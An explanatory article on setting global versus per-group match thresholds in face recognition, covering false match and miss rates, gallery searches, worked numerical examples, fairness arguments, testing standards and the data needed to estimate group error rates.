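# Per-group thresholds in face recognition and content moderation: error rates, fairness and the law

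## How a match threshold produces errors, and why the errors differ between groups

Face recognition software compares two images of faces and scores how similar they are. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the system treats the images as showing the same person. People use the technique to unlock phones, airlines to board passengers, police forces to search for suspects, and casinos and football stadiums to spot people they have banned.

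A single cut-off produces different error rates for different groups. Many algorithms wrongly match two women more often than two men, and two people born in West Africa or East Asia more often than two born in Eastern Europe. One possible remedy is to give the groups different cut-offs, so that strangers in every group run the same risk of a false match. Whether that works depends on why the groups differ, and whether it is legal depends on the country. Companies that filter online content face a similar choice with their safety classifiers, which are models that score text or images for harmful content. The companies can block, remove or review whatever scores above a cut-off.

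Much of the evidence on face recognition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that runs developers' algorithms on large collections of official photographs and publishes the error rates.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A modern algorithm first turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, using a neural network trained on labelled photographs to pick out what distinguishes one face from another. Most of the people it processes in use were not in the training set. A second component compares two templates and returns a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the templates are. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST study of 189 algorithms, stress that recognition always involves two images and often two people, so the age, sex and origin of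 both can affect the result.

Each developer picks its own scale for the scores. Some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides that explains the agency's published results. A threshold chosen for one algorithm therefore can't be carried over to another, and often can't be carried over to the next version of the same one. Scores are also not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two images show the same person. If it did, the scores would be calibrated, meaning that among pairs given probability p, a share p would be true matches.

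The threshold is the score at or above which the system declares a match. To find out how often a given threshold leads to mistakes, testers run comparisons whose right answer they already know. A genuine comparison pairs two images of the same person. An impostor comparison pairs images of two different people, who need have no intention of deceiving anyone. Each yields its own error rate:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that score at or above the threshold.
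- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that score below it. These errors are also known as misses.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if every pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than every pair showing different people. But among millions of people, some pairs (twins are the extreme case) will always look more alike than two photographs of one person taken years apart. So the operator has to choose a balance between the two error rates. Usually it starts from a tolerable false positive rate and looks up the threshold that should deliver it.

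That lookup can introduce a group difference that goes unnoticed. The table often comes from the developer's internal trials, and the people in those trials may differ from the people who will later walk past the camera. NIST warns that false positives will be more frequent than the operator expects if a group with higher impostor scores is common at the site but was rare in the trials.

The measured FMR also depends on which strangers the testers pair up. If they pair people at random, many comparisons will be between people such as a young man and an old woman, whom almost any algorithm can tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study by the US Department of Homeland Security and the contractor SAIC in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced false match rates a hundred times higher than random pairing did. NIST therefore uses pairs of demographically similar people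 for its demographic tables.

Nearly all systems use a global threshold, one that applies to everyone, usually because they cannot adjust to who is in the picture. Grother and colleagues borrow a distinction between differential performance and differential outcomes. Two groups show differential performance if their scores follow different distributions. They show a differential outcome only when someone applies a threshold and the difference produces unequal errors. Differential performance depends on the algorithm and the images, but a differential outcome also depends on the operator's choice of threshold.

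### From one comparison to a gallery search

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as when a phone checks the face at its camera against the face on file before unlocking. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the system looks for the best match to a new image (the probe) among a set of stored images (the gallery).

Searches have their own error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a candidate at or above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. NIST prefers to publish the miss rate, which is 100% minus TPIR, because readers tend to see little difference between percentages in the high nineties. For example, a fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% doubles the miss rate from 1.5% to 3%.

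If a search consists of N separate comparisons, its false positive rate follows from the false match rate of a single one. One comparison with a stranger avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. All N avoid it, assuming that they are independent, with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

and while N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this comes to roughly N × FMR. NIST gives the case of a casino that keeps a gallery of 500 known cheats and sets its threshold for an FMR of one in a million. Each innocent visitor then has a chance of about 1 in 2,000 of setting off an alert. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino should expect five false alerts daily.

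This scaling explains why differences between tiny false match rates matter. It also makes a person's risk depend on who else is in the gallery, since most false matches pair people of the same sex and similar origin. NIST's slides illustrate this with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the women's FMR is 1 in 100,000, the men's is 1 in 10 million, and no woman ever matches a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery returns a false candidate about 18% of the time (20% by the simpler formula), against 0.8% for a man. Equal FMRs would guarantee equal false alert rates only if the gallery held equal numbers of women and men. If the operator lowered the women's FMR to the men's level, the women's FPIR would drop to 0.2%, and the men's would be four times as high because the gallery holds four times as many men.

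The formula does not hold for every search algorithm. Some developers adjust the raw scores after the comparison, so that a pair's score depends on the other images in the gallery. Others arrange the gallery as a graph or an index and skip most of the N comparisons. With some algorithms the FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows, and Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups for several of these. Nobody can use one-to-one tests to predict how these systems behave, so they need separate search tests.

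Some police searches use no threshold. An investigator with a crime-scene image may ask for the 50 most similar faces, whatever their scores, and a human examiner then reviews them. Any search for someone outside the gallery returns 50 wrong people, so the FPIR is 100% for every group. Such a system has no threshold to adjust by group, and any unfairness must come from the ranking or the examiner.

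Where a threshold does apply, the system's use determines which error matters and who suffers it. Nearly everyone who boards a plane is in the airline's gallery, so the typical failure is a miss, and the passenger has to show a paper pass. At a stadium that checks faces against a watchlist, almost nobody is on the list, so most errors are false positives that affect bystanders.

### Where the group differences come from

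Misses and false matches have largely different causes. Misses depend strongly on image quality, according to *FRTE Demographics*, the web page where NIST collects its results. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned face under-exposed or a fair-skinned one over-exposed. If staff do not adjust the camera for a very tall or very short person, it captures the face at an angle. In both cases the new image resembles the stored one less, which lowers the genuine score.

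Grother and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. In US police mugshots, which photographers take under a standard designed for both dark and light skin, black people had the lowest miss rates. In hurried photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates than others. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two collections contain different people and the time between photographs also affects misses.

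False matches, by contrast, occur even when both photographs are excellent. NIST explains that they arise when an algorithm's scores are shifted for one group relative to another, so that two strangers from that group tend to score higher than two strangers from elsewhere. A likely reason is that the training images included few people from that group, so the network had few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. There is indirect evidence for this: a number of algorithms developed in China did not have the high false match rates on East Asian faces that algorithms from other countries had. Grother and colleagues did not set out to explain their results, however, and they acknowledge that some other feature of the development process may be responsible. Incentives may also have contributed, since developers who entered NIST's tests competed mainly to reduce misses overall and got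 no reward for equal false match rates.

Critics have faulted NIST for testing on images much cleaner than those from real deployments. They have a point about misses, because worse photographs produce more of them. For false matches, NIST replied that good images are enough to reveal the gap between groups, which seems right to me as far as it goes.

 Poor images may widen it or narrow it, depending on the algorithm, and NIST concedes that nobody has fully characterised the effect.

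One group's scores can differ from another's in two ways, and what a threshold can do depends on which applies. When plotted, each group's scores form two humps, one at low scores for impostor comparisons and one at high scores for genuine comparisons. With displacement, both humps sit further to the right but the gap between them is the same. With poorer separation, the humps are closer together or overlap more.

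Under a global threshold, a group whose scores are all shifted upward gets more false matches and fewer false non-matches. Grother and colleagues cite work at the Florida Institute of Technology that found this combination in mugshots of African Americans, compared with those of white Americans. Poorer separation between same-person and different-person scores can raise both error rates. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), by researchers at the same institute and the University of Notre Dame, describes a consensus that women often have both a higher FMR and a higher FNMR. A shift alone cannot produce that result, because moving both score distributions in the same direction raises one error rate and lowers the other.

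### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that impostor and genuine scores in two groups, A and B, each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Impostor scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Genuine scores average 6 in both. The two averages are therefore 6 apart in group A and 5.5 apart in group B, so B has the poorer separation.

A global threshold of 3.72 gives group A a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 and group B an FMR of 6.4 in 10,000. Both groups have a miss rate of 1.1%, because their scores for pairs of images of the same person are similar.

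The operator could now adopt an equal false-match target, the rule that every group should have the same FMR. The usual way to meet it is a per-group threshold, which depends on the demographic group the system assigns to a person. Raising B's threshold by 0.5, to 4.22, lowers its FMR to 1 in 10,000. But B's genuine scores are unchanged, so more of them now fall below the threshold, and B's misses rise to 3.8% while A's stay at 1.1%.

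The operator could instead apply a threshold of 4.22 to everyone. This is a worst-group ceiling, a global threshold high enough to keep even the worst-affected group's FMR at or below a chosen target. Both groups then have a miss rate of 3.8%. Group A's FMR falls to about 0.12 in 10,000, so the groups' FMRs remain unequal, though neither exceeds the target.

If B's genuine scores average 6.5 instead of 6, both of B's humps sit 0.5 to the right of A's, and the gap between the humps is 6 in each group. At the global threshold of 3.72, B's FMR is still 6.4 times A's, but its miss rate is only 0.3%. Raising B's threshold to 4.22 gives both groups an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and a miss rate of 1.1%.

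| Group B's genuine mean | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | FMR per 10,000, A | FMR per 10,000, B | Misses, A | Misses, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 1 | 6.4 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 3.72 | 4.22 | 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 0.12 | 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 6.5 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 1 | 6.4 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 6.5 | 3.72 | 4.22 | 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

To hold a group's FMR at 1 in 10,000, the threshold must sit 3.72 above that group's impostor mean. The share of misses is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 3.72 minus the gap between the group's two means, so it depends on the gap and not on where the distributions sit on the score scale. A separate threshold can therefore fully correct for a shift in a group's scores, but not for a smaller gap. With a gap of 5.5, group B needs a threshold of at least 4.22 to match A's false match rate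 and at most 3.72 to match A's miss rate, so no threshold can do both.

Real scores need not follow normal curves, and a real group may show both displacement and loss of separation. An operator can check by setting each group's threshold to the same FMR and comparing the remaining misses. Thresholds cannot remove any gap that remains. The operator still needs to know the error rates at the threshold actually in use. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that report misses only at equal false match rates, because people who pass through a system with a global threshold never experience those conditions.

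A ratio such as "six times as many false matches" applies only at a particular threshold. In the example, the same displacement of 0.5 makes B's FMR 3.4 times A's if the operator allows A an FMR of 1 in 100, and about 10 times A's at 1 in a million. The ratio is larger at strict thresholds, which searches of large galleries need, because they lie far out in the tail of the impostor scores, where a small shift changes the proportion of scores above the threshold by a large factor.

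An operator that finds a gap between groups can respond in four broad ways. It can keep one threshold for everyone, either at its present level or raised until the worst-affected group's false-match rate is within a set ceiling. It can set a separate threshold for each group, usually to meet the same false-match target. It can use score normalisation, which rescales the scores so that the same score reflects the same false-match risk for different people or groups. Or it can change something other than the threshold, such as the algorithm, the human review of matches or what it uses the system for.

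## The case for one threshold for everyone

Most operators already use a global threshold, and its defenders think it is also the right policy. They hold that how closely a face must match before a system acts should not depend on the person's race or sex. On this view, a man's group should not lead the police to stop him on a weaker match than they would need for his neighbour, or a border gate to require a stronger one.

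### The equal-treatment argument

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), biometrics researchers at the Idiap Research Institute, write in *Fairness in Biometrics* that separate thresholds "might not be ethical" because they impose disparate treatment. They also object that a system with separate thresholds needs each person's group, which another algorithm may have to infer if nobody has recorded it. That algorithm can make mistakes, and can make them more often for some groups than for others. With a global threshold, nobody has to record or infer anyone's race or sex while the system is running.

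If a system guesses a person's group from their face, a poor photograph could also both lower their match score and lead the system to apply the wrong threshold. For a similar reason, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) advise testers not to infer a person's group from the image being matched. A distorting lens, for example, could affect both the match and the apparent group.

A single threshold is also easy to audit, because there is only one number to check against the logs. NIST reports false matches for 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes), and under per-group thresholds each could need its own setting. Grother and colleagues point out that the operator, rather than the developer, would then have to find the right thresholds by testing and make its software capture demographic information.

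Grother and colleagues also worry about fraud. Suppose a border gate reads the traveller's group from the passport and applies that group's threshold. They expect a black market in stolen passports from countries with low thresholds, once impostors learn which countries those are. They acknowledge that the danger is limited, because an impostor would still do best with the passport of someone of the same age, sex and ethnicity, which is what impostors look for anyway. A global threshold doesn't remove the opportunity for fraud either. If one group has ten times the false match rate of another, its members already find it easier to pass as each other.

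### Measuring with one threshold and operating with one

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, is a standard for measuring and reporting differences in a biometric system's performance between demographic groups. It recommends applying the same global threshold to all groups and then calculating each group's false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR), according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026).

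Testers can express a gap as a difference or as a ratio. In the standard's example, false match rates of 1% and 3% differ by two percentage points, or by a factor of three. The standard prescribes no single fairness score, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes, and it leaves regulators and buyers to decide how much difference is acceptable. ISO (2024) already lists the standard as due for revision.

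The choice between differences and ratios can decide whether a system looks fair. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed a score based on differences:

FDR = 1 − (αA + (1 − α)B)

Here A is the largest gap in FMR between any two groups, B is the largest gap in FNMR, and α is the weight the tester gives to false matches. A score of 1 means no gap. An unfair system invented to test the measure still scored 0.963, even though one group's miss rate was 0.1% and another's was 7.1% at the same threshold. Differences in false match rates barely change the score, because rates of 1 in a million and 100 in a million differ by only about 0.0001. At the strict thresholds that face recognition needs, the ratio between groups' rates is much more informative.

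There is a strong case for measuring every group at one threshold, because the usual alternative makes the system look better than it is. Many academic papers choose the threshold that gives each group its highest accuracy and then compare those accuracies. Linghu and colleagues call the results "overly optimistic", since hardly anyone runs a system that way. They tested a smaller and a larger version of a standard network on photographs of people labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They compared error rates at one threshold using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors.

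| Measure | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, each group at its own best threshold | 95.43% | 95.99% |
| Spread of accuracy between groups (standard deviation) | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Gini coefficient of FMR, one threshold | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Gini coefficient of FNMR, one threshold | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The larger network is more accurate and fairer by the first method, but at one threshold it is less fair on both false matches and misses. The false match result may rest on very few errors. The Gini values published for this test set fall on levels about 0.06 apart, as they would if about eleven false matches were shared among four groups. Moving two of those from one group to another could account for the whole rise in the Gini value. But the larger network was also less even on two other test sets, for both false matches and misses.

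In the same paper, a method that rescales the scores narrowed both gaps at the global threshold but left the accuracy figures unchanged. A test that lets each group's threshold move with its scores cannot detect that one group's scores are shifted up or down. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) makes the same criticism of ROC curves, which plot the share of genuine pairs accepted against the false match rate. Comparing two groups' curves at the same false match rate means comparing them at two different thresholds.

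None of this settles which thresholds an operator should adopt. The underlying principle is that a test should use the settings people will face, so if an operator used separate thresholds, testing at those thresholds would give accurate results, not optimistic ones. The standard defines "differential treatment" as taking different actions depending on a person's demographic group, and separate thresholds seem to fit that definition. But the standard covers measurement and reporting, so it is weak support for the view that operators should use the same threshold for everyone.

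### The worst-group ceiling

To set a worst-group ceiling, an operator chooses the highest false match rate it will accept for anyone, finds the threshold at which each group's impostor comparisons produce that rate, and applies the highest of those thresholds to everybody. If t(g) is the threshold that group g needs, the ceiling is

T = max t(g), taken over all groups g.

Grother and colleagues describe a system whose policy allows a false match rate of 1 in 5,000. The threshold meets that limit for one group, but an audit finds a rate of 1 in 1,000 in another. The operator then raises the threshold for everyone until the second group's rate is also within the limit. The operator needs to know people's groups during the audit but not when the system runs, so most of the equal-treatment argument still applies.

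The audit requires many comparisons, though. If a tester sees no false matches in N comparisons, the true rate is probably below 3/N, by a statistical rule of thumb. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes at least 300,000 impostor comparisons within each group, and more in practice because testers reuse photographs. The choice of groups also affects the ceiling, which depends on the worst group measured. Splitting "women" by age and origin can only raise the ceiling or leave it unchanged.

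The higher threshold increases misses for every group, but not equally. If one group's scores are simply shifted upward, most of the extra misses fall on the other group. In the earlier two-group example, with both of B's score distributions shifted, the higher threshold raises A's miss rate from 1.1% to 3.8% and B's from 0.3% to 1.1%. The mugshots in the Florida Institute of Technology study show a similar pattern, so a higher threshold there would add misses for white Americans, who already had more.

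One objection to the ceiling is that it levels down, meaning that it makes some people worse off without making anyone better off. If each group had its own threshold set to the same target, the worst-affected group would have the same threshold as under the ceiling, and so the same error rates. The other groups would have fewer misses, and their false match rates, though higher than under the ceiling, would still meet the target.

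The objection depends on separate thresholds being an acceptable alternative. Someone who has ruled them out as unequal treatment will instead compare the ceiling with the old global threshold, and the worst-affected group does better under the ceiling. Even if separate thresholds are allowed, the drop in the other groups' false matches may be worth the extra misses. In the two-group example, the ceiling gives group A about 0.9 fewer false matches per 10,000 impostor comparisons and about 260 more misses per 10,000 genuine ones. If the two kinds of comparison are equally common, that is worthwhile only if a false match is at least about 300 times as bad as a miss. With 10,000 impostor comparisons for every genuine one, it is worthwhile even if a false match is only about 3% as bad as a miss.

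### Phones, border gates and watchlists

Whether the ceiling is a good idea depends on how much harm each error does and how often strangers are compared. NIST calls the relative importance of differences in the two errors "highly application dependent".

The person trying to unlock a phone is usually its owner. If the phone fails to recognize them, the error "might be merely an inconvenience", as Patrick Grother said in NIST's announcement of its 2019 study, because they can try again. A false match is much worse because it opens the phone to somebody else, but it can happen only when somebody else tries. The people with the best opportunity are often relatives, who tend to share the owner's ethnicity, so owners in a group with a high false match rate have less secure phones. Whether to fix that with a stricter threshold for everyone, which would make every owner's attempts fail more often,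 is a close call.

At a border gate, a miss delays a legitimate traveller, while a false match lets someone through on another person's passport. False matches mainly harm the state and do little direct harm to travellers from the group that has more of them. The main effect of raising the threshold for everyone would be better security and longer queues.

A police watchlist reverses these positions. Almost everyone who passes the camera is not on the list, and a false match can lead to a false accusation or detention. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) mentions a Black person in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. A miss benefits the wanted person and harms the police and the public. The levelling-down objection is much weaker here, because innocent people in every group gain from a higher threshold. But a higher threshold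 also means that police lose leads, which was a serious problem for the UK police when the threshold on their national database went up.

Grother and colleagues suggest that an operator might reasonably leave the threshold unchanged when few people from the affected group use the system, such as elderly people entering a nightclub. That makes sense if the aim is to limit total security failures, but it is a poor answer to a complaint of unfairness, because each elderly visitor runs the same risk however few of them there are.

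### Whether a uniform rule is neutral

A global threshold is neutral in the sense that nobody's group affects the score they need. But when the groups' scores differ, it does not require equally strong evidence for everyone. In the two-group example, a score at or above the shared threshold in group A is about 9,900 times as likely from two photographs of one person as from photographs of two strangers, compared with only about 1,500 times as likely in group B.

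*Fairness in Biometrics* includes a small demonstration in which a real network, using one threshold, rejected two genuine pairs of photographs of women and accepted two of men. The researchers hand-picked the pairs, but chose ones with scores close to the average for each sex, so a typical woman would have failed that test where a typical man passed.

Unequal errors don't always mean that the algorithm is worse at telling one group's faces apart. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) measured the separation between genuine and impostor scores in four groups. The separation was greatest for African-American men, so they would have had the fewest misses if each group had its own threshold, set to give the same false match rate. At the shared threshold, they had more false matches than white men because of where that threshold fell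 in their range of scores.

The threshold also depends on whose faces the developer used to set it. *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) argues that the result is skewed for groups the sample represents badly, and *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) describes global thresholds that work well for majority groups and poorly for others. A different sample would have given a different threshold, also applied to everyone, that distributed the errors differently.

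Defenders can reply that nobody intended this distribution of errors, whereas separate thresholds sort people by race on purpose, a distinction that matters in law. It is less persuasive as a moral defence once an audit has found the gap, because the operator then knows who will bear the errors and can choose another setting. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel, who do not rely on this defence, call a system fair only if all groups have about the same FMR and the same FNMR at the same threshold. An operator cannot meet that condition just by treating everyone's score alike, because the algorithm must first produce comparable scores.

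## The case for a separate threshold for each group

The argument for separate thresholds is that people have an interest in not being mistaken for someone else, and little interest in being held to the same score as their neighbour, since the developer made up the scale. On this view, fairness means that the risk of a false match between strangers is the same in every group, and the operator should choose whatever thresholds achieve this.

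Separate thresholds can also make matches similarly strong evidence in each group, which addresses the worry that the police might stop one man on a weaker match than his neighbour. In the earlier two-group example, the shared threshold exposed group B to action on weaker evidence. The strength of that evidence, (1 − FNMR) / FMR, was about 9,900 in group A but 1,500 in group B. With a separate threshold for each group, it is about 9,900 in group A and 9,600 in group B.

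A stricter threshold for group B causes extra misses in that group. On a watchlist, the police miss more of the people they are looking for, but innocent passers-by are better protected, so the argument for a separate threshold looks good. On a phone, the extra misses affect the owners in group B, whose phones fail to recognise them more often.

### Setting the thresholds

The operator first chooses a target false match rate, α. It then gathers photographs of people whose group it knows, compares strangers within each group, and finds the score that only a share α of those comparisons reach. If Q(g) is the quantile function of group g's impostor scores, the threshold is

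t(g) = Q(g)(1 − α)

With a million impostor comparisons and a target of 1 false match in 10,000, the operator sets the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. It needs genuine comparisons only afterwards, to estimate how many misses each group will have. It should check the thresholds on people who were not in the first sample, and repeat the whole process when the developer updates the algorithm.

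Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *OneFace*, did this for four groups in a public collection of face photographs:

| | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 0.455 | 0.403 | 0.384 | 0.419 |
| Misses at that threshold | 7.7% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Threshold for an FMR of 1 in 100,000 | 0.511 | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.478 |
| Misses at that threshold | 13.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

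A single threshold of 0.443 would give the Caucasian group a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The African group's rate would be more than ten times as high, because it needs a threshold of 0.455 to get down to even 1 in 10,000. Separate thresholds close this gap, but the African and Asian groups then have about one and a half times the Caucasian group's miss rate.

### How many comparisons a group needs

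A tester who runs 100,000 impostor comparisons at a true false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 should expect one false match, but has a 37% chance of seeing none. The highest score in such a sample is therefore a poor guide to where to set the threshold. If none of the 300,000 comparisons mentioned earlier produces a false match, they are enough to confirm that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, but estimating the rate takes more comparisons.

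Testers often follow the "Rule of 30", explained in a presentation at NIST (2015), and run enough comparisons to expect 30 errors. For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 3 million comparisons in each group. A count of 30 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the true rate will usually lie within 30% of the estimate.

This holds only if the comparisons are independent, an assumption that the testing standard, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), attaches to the rule. In practice they are not. About 2,450 people with one photograph each supply 3 million pairs, but each person then appears in 2,449 of them, and someone with a common sort of face can produce many false matches at once. Let V be the variance of a single comparison's outcome and C the covariance between two comparisons that share a person. With G people, the variance of the estimated rate is

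[2 / (G(G − 1))] × [V + 2(G − 2)C]

As G grows, this approaches 4C/G. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of people, and extra photographs of the same people add little.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested what happens when analysts ignore the fact that the same people appear in several comparisons. They simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five photographs each, and calculated confidence intervals in six ways. Three could have led an analyst to conclude that one algorithm was worse. They recommend a version of the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, that accounts for this overlap, and they warn that the problem is acute for small subgroups defined by several characteristics. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022) also point out that differences between groups can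 appear by chance alone.

Separate thresholds can still leave groups with unequal risks if their true false match rates differ from the target. If one group's rate is 30% above the target and another's is 30% below, the first group has almost twice as many false matches. This is still a large improvement if the original gap was a hundredfold, but it may be no improvement if the gap was twofold.

Searches need even lower FMRs. By Grother and colleagues' formula, limiting false alerts to 1% of searches of a million-person gallery requires an FMR of 1 in 100 million. Estimating that rate from single comparisons would take 3 billion comparisons, or roughly 77,000 people, in each group. The operator would do better to run whole searches, because at a false alert rate of 1%, searching for 3,000 people who are not in the gallery should produce the 30 errors.

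### Balanced Faces in the Wild

Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition*, gave an early demonstration of separate thresholds. They assembled Balanced Faces in the Wild, a collection of 20,000 photographs, 25 for each of 800 people. It has eight subgroups of 100 people: Asian, Black, Indian and White, each split by sex. Software proposed candidates based on their names and faces, and the researchers checked them by hand. They ran SphereFace, a published recognition network. About 85% of its training images showed White people.

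At a single threshold, false match rates differed by up to a factor of two. They were mostly above the target for women and below it for men. Separate thresholds brought nearly every subgroup to its target.

The effect on misses is harder to interpret. At a target of 1 in 10,000, the share of genuine pairs that the system accepted rose from 47.4% to 47.9% on average, and in all eight subgroups. But a subgroup with too many false matches needs a higher threshold, which can only reject more genuine pairs. Some of the gain must therefore come from a difference between the two calculations other than the equalised false match rates, perhaps in how the researchers averaged over parts of the data. The sample was also small. With about 85,000 impostor pairs per subgroup, the researchers could expect eight or nine false matches at 1 in 10,000, and fewer than one at 1 in 100,000.

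Robinson's thesis, *Automatic Face Understanding*, lists the best threshold for each subgroup and the resulting accuracy, meaning the share of all pairs the system classified correctly.

| Subgroup | Own threshold | Accuracy, global threshold | Accuracy, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.235 | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Asian men | 0.274 | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Black women | 0.267 | 93.4% | 95.5% |
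| Black men | 0.254 | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Indian women | 0.299 | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Indian men | 0.295 | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| White women | 0.242 | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| White men | 0.222 | 91.8% | 97.3% |
| Average | 0.261 | 92.5% | 95.5% |

Average accuracy rises by three percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst subgroups narrows from 7.3 points to 5.7. But White men gain the most, moving from below average to first place, while Asian women stay last.

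These thresholds also appear to maximise accuracy, which can work against equal false match rates. Asian women get a lower threshold than Asian men. But *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (Robinson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a global threshold meant to give 1 false match in 10,000 gives Asian women about 1 in 7,500, so they needed a higher threshold to meet the target. An operator who wants equal false match rates should therefore not copy thresholds that a developer tuned for accuracy.

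The 2021 paper names a different network from the 2020 paper, but its acceptance rates under global and separate thresholds match the 2020 rates to three decimal places, so it is not an independent check on the earlier gains.

### Who still has more misses

Other experiments help show when separate thresholds are enough. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) compares women and men in four sets of photographs. In the three sets taken under controlled conditions, one fixed threshold would have given women ten times as many false matches as men. When each sex had its own threshold for the same false match rate, much higher for women, their accuracy was nearly the same. In the fourth set, of uncontrolled photographs, the thresholds differed less, but women and men had very different accuracy even at equal false match rates, so separate thresholds would leave most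 of that gap in place.

Women may commonly have higher rates of both false matches and misses than men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes this pattern among Caucasian, African-American and Asian women. A higher threshold for women would then add misses to the group that already had more of them.

When each racial group has its own threshold, the group with more misses depends on the algorithm. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, the 2019 study that Grother and colleagues credit with suggesting a threshold for each group, tested four algorithms on mugshots of 13,119 people. With each group's threshold set to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, white people had fewer misses on two of the algorithms and African Americans had fewer on the other two. An operator has to test its own algorithm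 to find out which group would have more misses.

### Knowing a person's group

Separate thresholds work only if the system can identify which one to apply. In their main experiment, Robinson, Livitz and colleagues assumed that the ethnicity of the person in the query image was known. They report similar results with software estimates of ethnicity, but don't publish the figures. By 2021 Robinson's team had become more sceptical, calling it "impractical for most use cases" to assume that an operator knows each person's group and has test data for every group. They changed the algorithm's features instead.

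Official records, such as the passport at a border gate, are one source of information about a person's group. Passports already record sex and date of birth but generally not race, and country of birth is a poor substitute for race where many people have migrated. For its own analysis by birthplace, NIST used only 24 countries with low levels of long-distance immigration, but a border gate also has to serve people born elsewhere.

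Software could also infer the group from the template. A classifier that Robinson's team trained on templates identified the correct subgroup, out of eight, about 93% of the time. It was right for 97.4% of Asian men but only 84.8% of White men, and labelled 8.6% of White men as Indian men. With the thresholds in the thesis, the mislabelled men would need a score of 0.295 instead of 0.222 to match, so more of them would fail to match their own photographs.

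The damage from such mistakes depends on the size of the original gap. Suppose that a share e of group B receives group A's threshold, at which B's false match rate is r times the target. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the match scores, B's actual rate is

α × [(1 − e) + e × r]

In the two-group example r is 6.4, so a classifier that is wrong about 10% of group B leaves group B's rate at 1.54 times the target, which is far better than 6.4 times. If r is 100, the same classifier leaves the rate at almost 11 times the target. The classifier may also well misclassify the same people every time, which would create a new inequality within the group that the average doesn't show.

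A defender can reply that a "wrong" label is sometimes harmless. If a man's face resembles those of another group in the features the matcher uses, that group's threshold may predict his risk better than his own group's would. Some researchers therefore drop demographic labels and use software to sort faces into clusters of similar appearance. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives each cluster its own threshold for spotting faked images, and compares this with FairCal, a method that uses clusters to correct face recognition scores. With clusters, the operator does not have to assign anyone a race when making a decision. An auditor would still need demographic labels to check that risk was equal across races.

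### Mixed backgrounds and combined groups

People of mixed background do not fit a table with one row per race. Robinson and colleagues concede that a single discrete label describes no one precisely. One workable rule is to apply the highest threshold among the groups a person might belong to. If that threshold is high enough for the person's actual risk of a false match, the false match rate stays within the target, but the person may be missed more often than members of any group with a lower threshold. The operator could instead set a threshold from impostor comparisons among people of the same mixed background, if it could find enough such people.

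Combining race, sex and age multiplies the number of groups. For the 50 groups in NIST's tables, the Rule of 30 at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 150 million comparisons in total, which takes more than 120,000 people with one photograph each. Coarser groups need less data but hide differences within each group. A threshold that is right for women on average can leave elderly women with too many false matches, since NIST found higher false match rates among the oldest and youngest people.

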